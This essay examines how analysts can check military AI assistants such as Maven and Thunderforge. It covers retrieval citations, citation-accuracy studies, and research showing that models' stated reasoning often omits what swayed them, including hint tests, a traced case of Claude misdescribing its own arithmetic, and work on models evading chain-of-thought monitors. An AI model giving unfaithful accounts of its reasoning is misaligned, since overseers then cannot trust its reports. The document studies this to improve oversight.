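NDTV, citing a Wired report, describes a Palantir demonstration in which the system alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite images and the analyst asks a chatbot about it. The analyst is checking one AI's detection by asking another, which may have access only to the first one's output.

Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed to targeting in the war with Iran. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it as a sophisticated interface that helped coordinate Maven's other programs and did not directly recommend targets. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the school in Minab. Other reports said commanders received target lists ranked with a language model's help. These accounts may be compatible, since a model that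 only collects and orders other programs' results still affects which results a person reads first.

The system no longer uses Claude. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying in September that Maven had switched "months ago". The BBC reported in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether (republished in Spanish by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the replacements are models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as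 open-weight models, and that application developers choose among them.

Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Neither remark is evidence of which model cites its sources most accurately. In the experiments with planning displays, the screen users liked best was not the one that helped them make the best decisions.

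Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, also said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, or four hours per strike. The new one takes 14.4 seconds per strike, which leaves the planner no time to open even one cited document for each. Sankar was describing planning, so other staff may still spend much longer checking each target.

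### What the assistants offer for checking

Palantir publishes detailed instructions for the commercial versions of these tools. Palantir's *AIP Threads [Beta]* describes the commercial product in nearly the same words that CSIS quotes for Maven Threads, so the two probably share many features, though the military version may differ.

| Feature of the commercial tools | What a user or investigator can see | Main limit |
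|---|---|---|
| Citations | A link to the source document, often to the page, or to a database object | The model has to write them |
| "View reasoning" | An account of the model's reasoning, below each reply | It may leave out what determined the answer |
| Trace of steps | Which searches and tools the assistant used | It does not show why the model preferred one result |
| Session logs | The question, the retrieved material, each tool's result and the final reply | An administrator has to set up their export |
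| Confirmation | A proposed change to the data, which waits for the user's approval | Designers can let the change run automatically |

Ordinary software records the trace and the logs, including which database the assistant searched and which entry it received, so unlike the stated reasoning, they do not depend on the model's own description of its work. Palantir's *Get Session Trace* describes a list of steps such as retrieving context and calling tools. If the list for the depot question shows only one database search, the analyst knows that the assistant never looked at a recent picture, however thorough its reply sounds.

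The logs are mainly useful afterwards, when an investigator could use the events listed in Palantir's *Session logging* to reconstruct a whole conversation and find out where a false statement came from. The list has no event for a user opening a citation, so unless the military version adds one, the logs would not show whether the analyst had opened the depot entry.

Thunderforge, a planning assistant, is the other well-documented American project. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reports that the military wanted software to summarise large volumes of information, draft operation plans, play out courses of action in war games, and compare their advantages and risks. The military asked bidders for speed "while maintaining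 rigor and human judgment", but the announcement did not describe citations or logs. Defense One (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command would use the system in the second half of its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, in which staff plan against a simulated enemy.

Thunderforge appears to support checking mainly by criticising plans. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes several AI agents that examine a plan from the viewpoints of different parts of the armed forces and flag weaknesses that human planners have missed. This could help staff who have settled on a plan too early. The criticism is less useful if all the agents share a model and a database.

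### How a citation gets attached

A language model that answers from what it learned in training has no particular document to cite. Retrieval provides sources by searching a collection for relevant passages and adding them to the model's input along with the question. The model writes its answer from those passages and adds a citation marker that the interface turns into a link.

For large documents, Palantir's *Getting started* describes a mode that splits the text into chunks of 4,096 characters, each overlapping the next by 512. Another program converts every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A common measure of how closely a question q matches a chunk c is

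similarity = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

where q and c are the two lists of numbers, q · c multiplies them item by item and adds the results, and |q| and |c| are their lengths. The software passes the closest matches to the model.

A 40-page report of 120,000 characters makes 34 such chunks. If the model receives only the five most similar to the question, it gets about 17% of the report. Suppose a passage about the depot's garages has a similarity of 0.9 to the question, and a line on page 31 about a bus company's lease has 0.3. The model will then describe the garages, with an accurate link, and never receive the line that would have changed the answer. Palantir also offers a mode that gives the model the full text, but this works only for documents short enough to fit in the model's context window.

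### Three ways a citation can fail

In the depot example, each kind of failure needs a different check.

| Failure | What the analyst sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The source is missing | "Traffic has increased this month", with no link | A glance at the screen |
| The source does not support the claim | The same sentence, with a link to a report of one parked lorry | Reading the linked page |
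| The source is wrong, and the model cites it faithfully | "The site is a military vehicle depot", with a link to the old database entry | Evidence from somewhere else |

Whether an assistant cites its sources depends partly on its settings. Palantir's *Citations* explains that assistants cite documents and database objects automatically, but results from other tools carry no citation unless the designer instructs the model to write one. An administrator can also switch citations off for everyone. The choice of model matters too. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might cite less often than its other models unless explicitly instructed to, and that it was unlikely to cite at all when users asked for a structured format. Military reports usually have a fixed format, so a headquarters that changes its model should count the citations again.

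A citation makes an unsupported claim harder to notice because the link looks like evidence. Palantir's interface displays a citation if the model writes it in the correct format. The company describes no step that checks whether the cited page supports the claim, and it tells users to verify the answers themselves.

The third failure would have been the relevant one at Minab, because an assistant with access only to the Defense Intelligence Agency's entry could have cited it correctly.

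### How accurate citations are

Most measurements come from civilian products. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the answers of four search tools that used language models. They measured two things:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

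Citations fully supported 51.5% of the statements (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence beside them (precision). The tools whose answers people found most fluent and useful tended to have the least accurate citations. The researchers suggested that some tools copied closely from their sources, which made their answers accurate but clumsy or less relevant.

Two years later, *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found similar results for medical questions. About 30% of the individual statements by GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited, and nearly half of its replies contained at least one such statement.

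Legal research is closer to intelligence work, because in both, professionals search a curated collection and a wrong answer can do serious harm. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal assistants in *Hallucination-Free?* and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if its source did not support it. The assistants from two leading publishers hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases, although the publishers had promoted retrieval as a remedy. One assistant presented a legal test for abortion restrictions as current after the Supreme Court had overruled the decision behind it. This error resembles the outdated depot entry, because the cited case was real and had once been good law.

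All these products ran on models that are now several generations old, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes. There are no public figures for Maven or Thunderforge. Even a low error rate adds up over a long document, though. If 98% of claims have proper support and errors are independent, the chance that a summary with 20 claims contains no unsupported one is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

One summary in three would then contain at least one bad claim. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each link needs ten minutes to find that claim. A second program could compare each sentence with its cited passage and send the doubtful ones to the analyst first. The program would still pass the depot entry because that sentence matches its source.

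### Why stated reasoning may differ from the cause

Palantir's *Tools* describes a "View reasoning" option under each reply that lets users investigate the process behind it. A model writes its reasoning in the same way as its answer, one piece of a word at a time, and the calculations behind each piece never appear in the text. Users may still take the text for a record of that process. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. Such training encourages the model to write steps that help it reach the answer, but does not require it to list everything that influenced the result.

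Researchers test for the difference by planting a hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a clue to the answer. One clue was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. Others included a visual pattern that marked the right answer in earlier examples, and information that someone had supposedly obtained without permission. If a model chose another option without the clue but switched to the suggested one with it, the clue had probably caused the change. The team then checked whether the reasoning mentioned it:

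faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning admits using the hint / all switched answers

They also corrected for answers that would have changed by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using the hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. For hints that involved misconduct, the rates were 20% and 29%. Both models were less faithful on harder questions. Unfaithful accounts also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

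In a headquarters, the hint might be an officer's own opinion. Suppose an officer types, "We think this is a missile store. What do the reports show?" The assistant might agree because of the first sentence but cite only the reports as its reasons. The officer would then count the reply as a second opinion, even though it was based partly on the officer's own.

Some researchers think this kind of test makes stated reasoning look worse than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might change which facts a model considers, and the text could describe those facts accurately. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which a model mentions the hint only when checking its final answer, although the hint did not influence its reasoning. A search for the hint's wording would misjudge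 both cases. The paper's experiments used small models, with at most eight billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training).

This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but an incomplete account can still mislead the officer with the missile store, because it omits the sentence that would have shown that the agreement was not independent.

Newer research suggests that no single rate will apply everywhere. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than ordinary language models, although that comparison used only one kind of hint, a user's stated opinion. It also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test with only one of these kinds of hint would have suggested that the model acknowledges nearly all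 hints or almost none. Other researchers distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how easily an observer can detect what matters from the text, and found that monitorability varied sharply between families of models. The Pentagon therefore can't assume that a result for Claude applies to the models that replaced it.

Some arithmetic shows how little a clean account proves. Suppose that an officer's opinion sways 20% of an assistant's answers and that the reasoning admits this in a quarter of those cases, with no false admissions. If the reasoning mentions no such influence, the chance that the opinion swayed the answer is

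(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 16%

Reading the reasoning reduced the officer's doubt only from 20% to 16%, whereas an admission would have settled the matter. A safer remedy is to leave the opinion out of the prompt, or to ask again without it in a new conversation and compare the answers.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid the problem by examining a model's calculations directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers. They built a second model that imitates the first using parts called features, which people can often interpret. They then drew a graph of how the features affected one another and the answer.

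When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas becoming active before the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This showed that the intermediate step helped to cause the answer, which they could not have established by reading the text.

The method also revealed cases where the model's account of its own reasoning was false. Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. In another case, a user suggested an answer to a difficult calculation. The graph showed the model working backwards from that answer to find steps that would lead to it, although the written steps looked like an ordinary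 solution.

A reliable tool of this kind could show an intelligence analyst whether an answer depended on a satellite report or on the officer's opinion. In 2025, the method was far from ready for that. The researchers got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and understanding a graph took a person hours even for prompts of a few dozen words. The graph also describes the imitation, which may differ from the real model, so it may misrepresent how the real model reached its answer. Anthropic has since used related methods to examine models before releasing them, which suits developers who have weeks to study a system.

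Public descriptions of Maven and Thunderforge mention no tool that shows operators a model's internal workings, though classified systems could contain one. Even a perfect tool of this kind could not reveal that the depot entry was out of date.

### Useful notes or misplaced trust

There is still a good case for displaying stated reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner et al., 2025) distinguishes reasoning that merely justifies an answer from reasoning that a model needs to reach it. Most hint tests involve the first kind, since a model can copy a suggested answer without writing anything down. A model comparing fuel, distance and arrival times for six aircraft may need the written steps as working memory, much as a person needs paper for long division. The text must then contain much of the real calculation, so an analyst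 may be able to find a wrong fuel figure in it.

Written steps can help even when they don't reflect how the model reached its answer. A line such as "the depot entry dates from 2020" gives the analyst a specific claim to check. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation is useful for a single decision if it makes the answer easier to verify.

The argument against explanations is that they can make wrong answers more persuasive, as the experiments on overreliance found. Language models write well about almost anything, so readers can't rely on confused writing to show them that the writer doesn't know the subject. Headquarters may add to the pressure to use these models. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring a product into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once. The official wanted them to learn a new skill and said that the technology was "not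 perfect", but a rule that requires staff to use AI without requiring them to check its output rewards only use.

The case against showing the assistant's written reasoning is stronger for target vetting, where the main danger is a plausible answer based on a bad record. In planning, the written steps are worth having because an analyst can recalculate a fuel figure or question an assumption. In both cases, the display could put the sources and their dates first, list the searches the assistant did not make, and keep the reasoning one click away for anyone checking for mistakes.

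A buyer can test whether this works by planting errors, as in the trial suggested for the tank-finding aid. Some summaries would have missing links, links to irrelevant pages or accurate links to outdated records. If analysts accept more of these bad summaries when they can read the model's stated reasoning, the buyer should show that reasoning only to the engineers.
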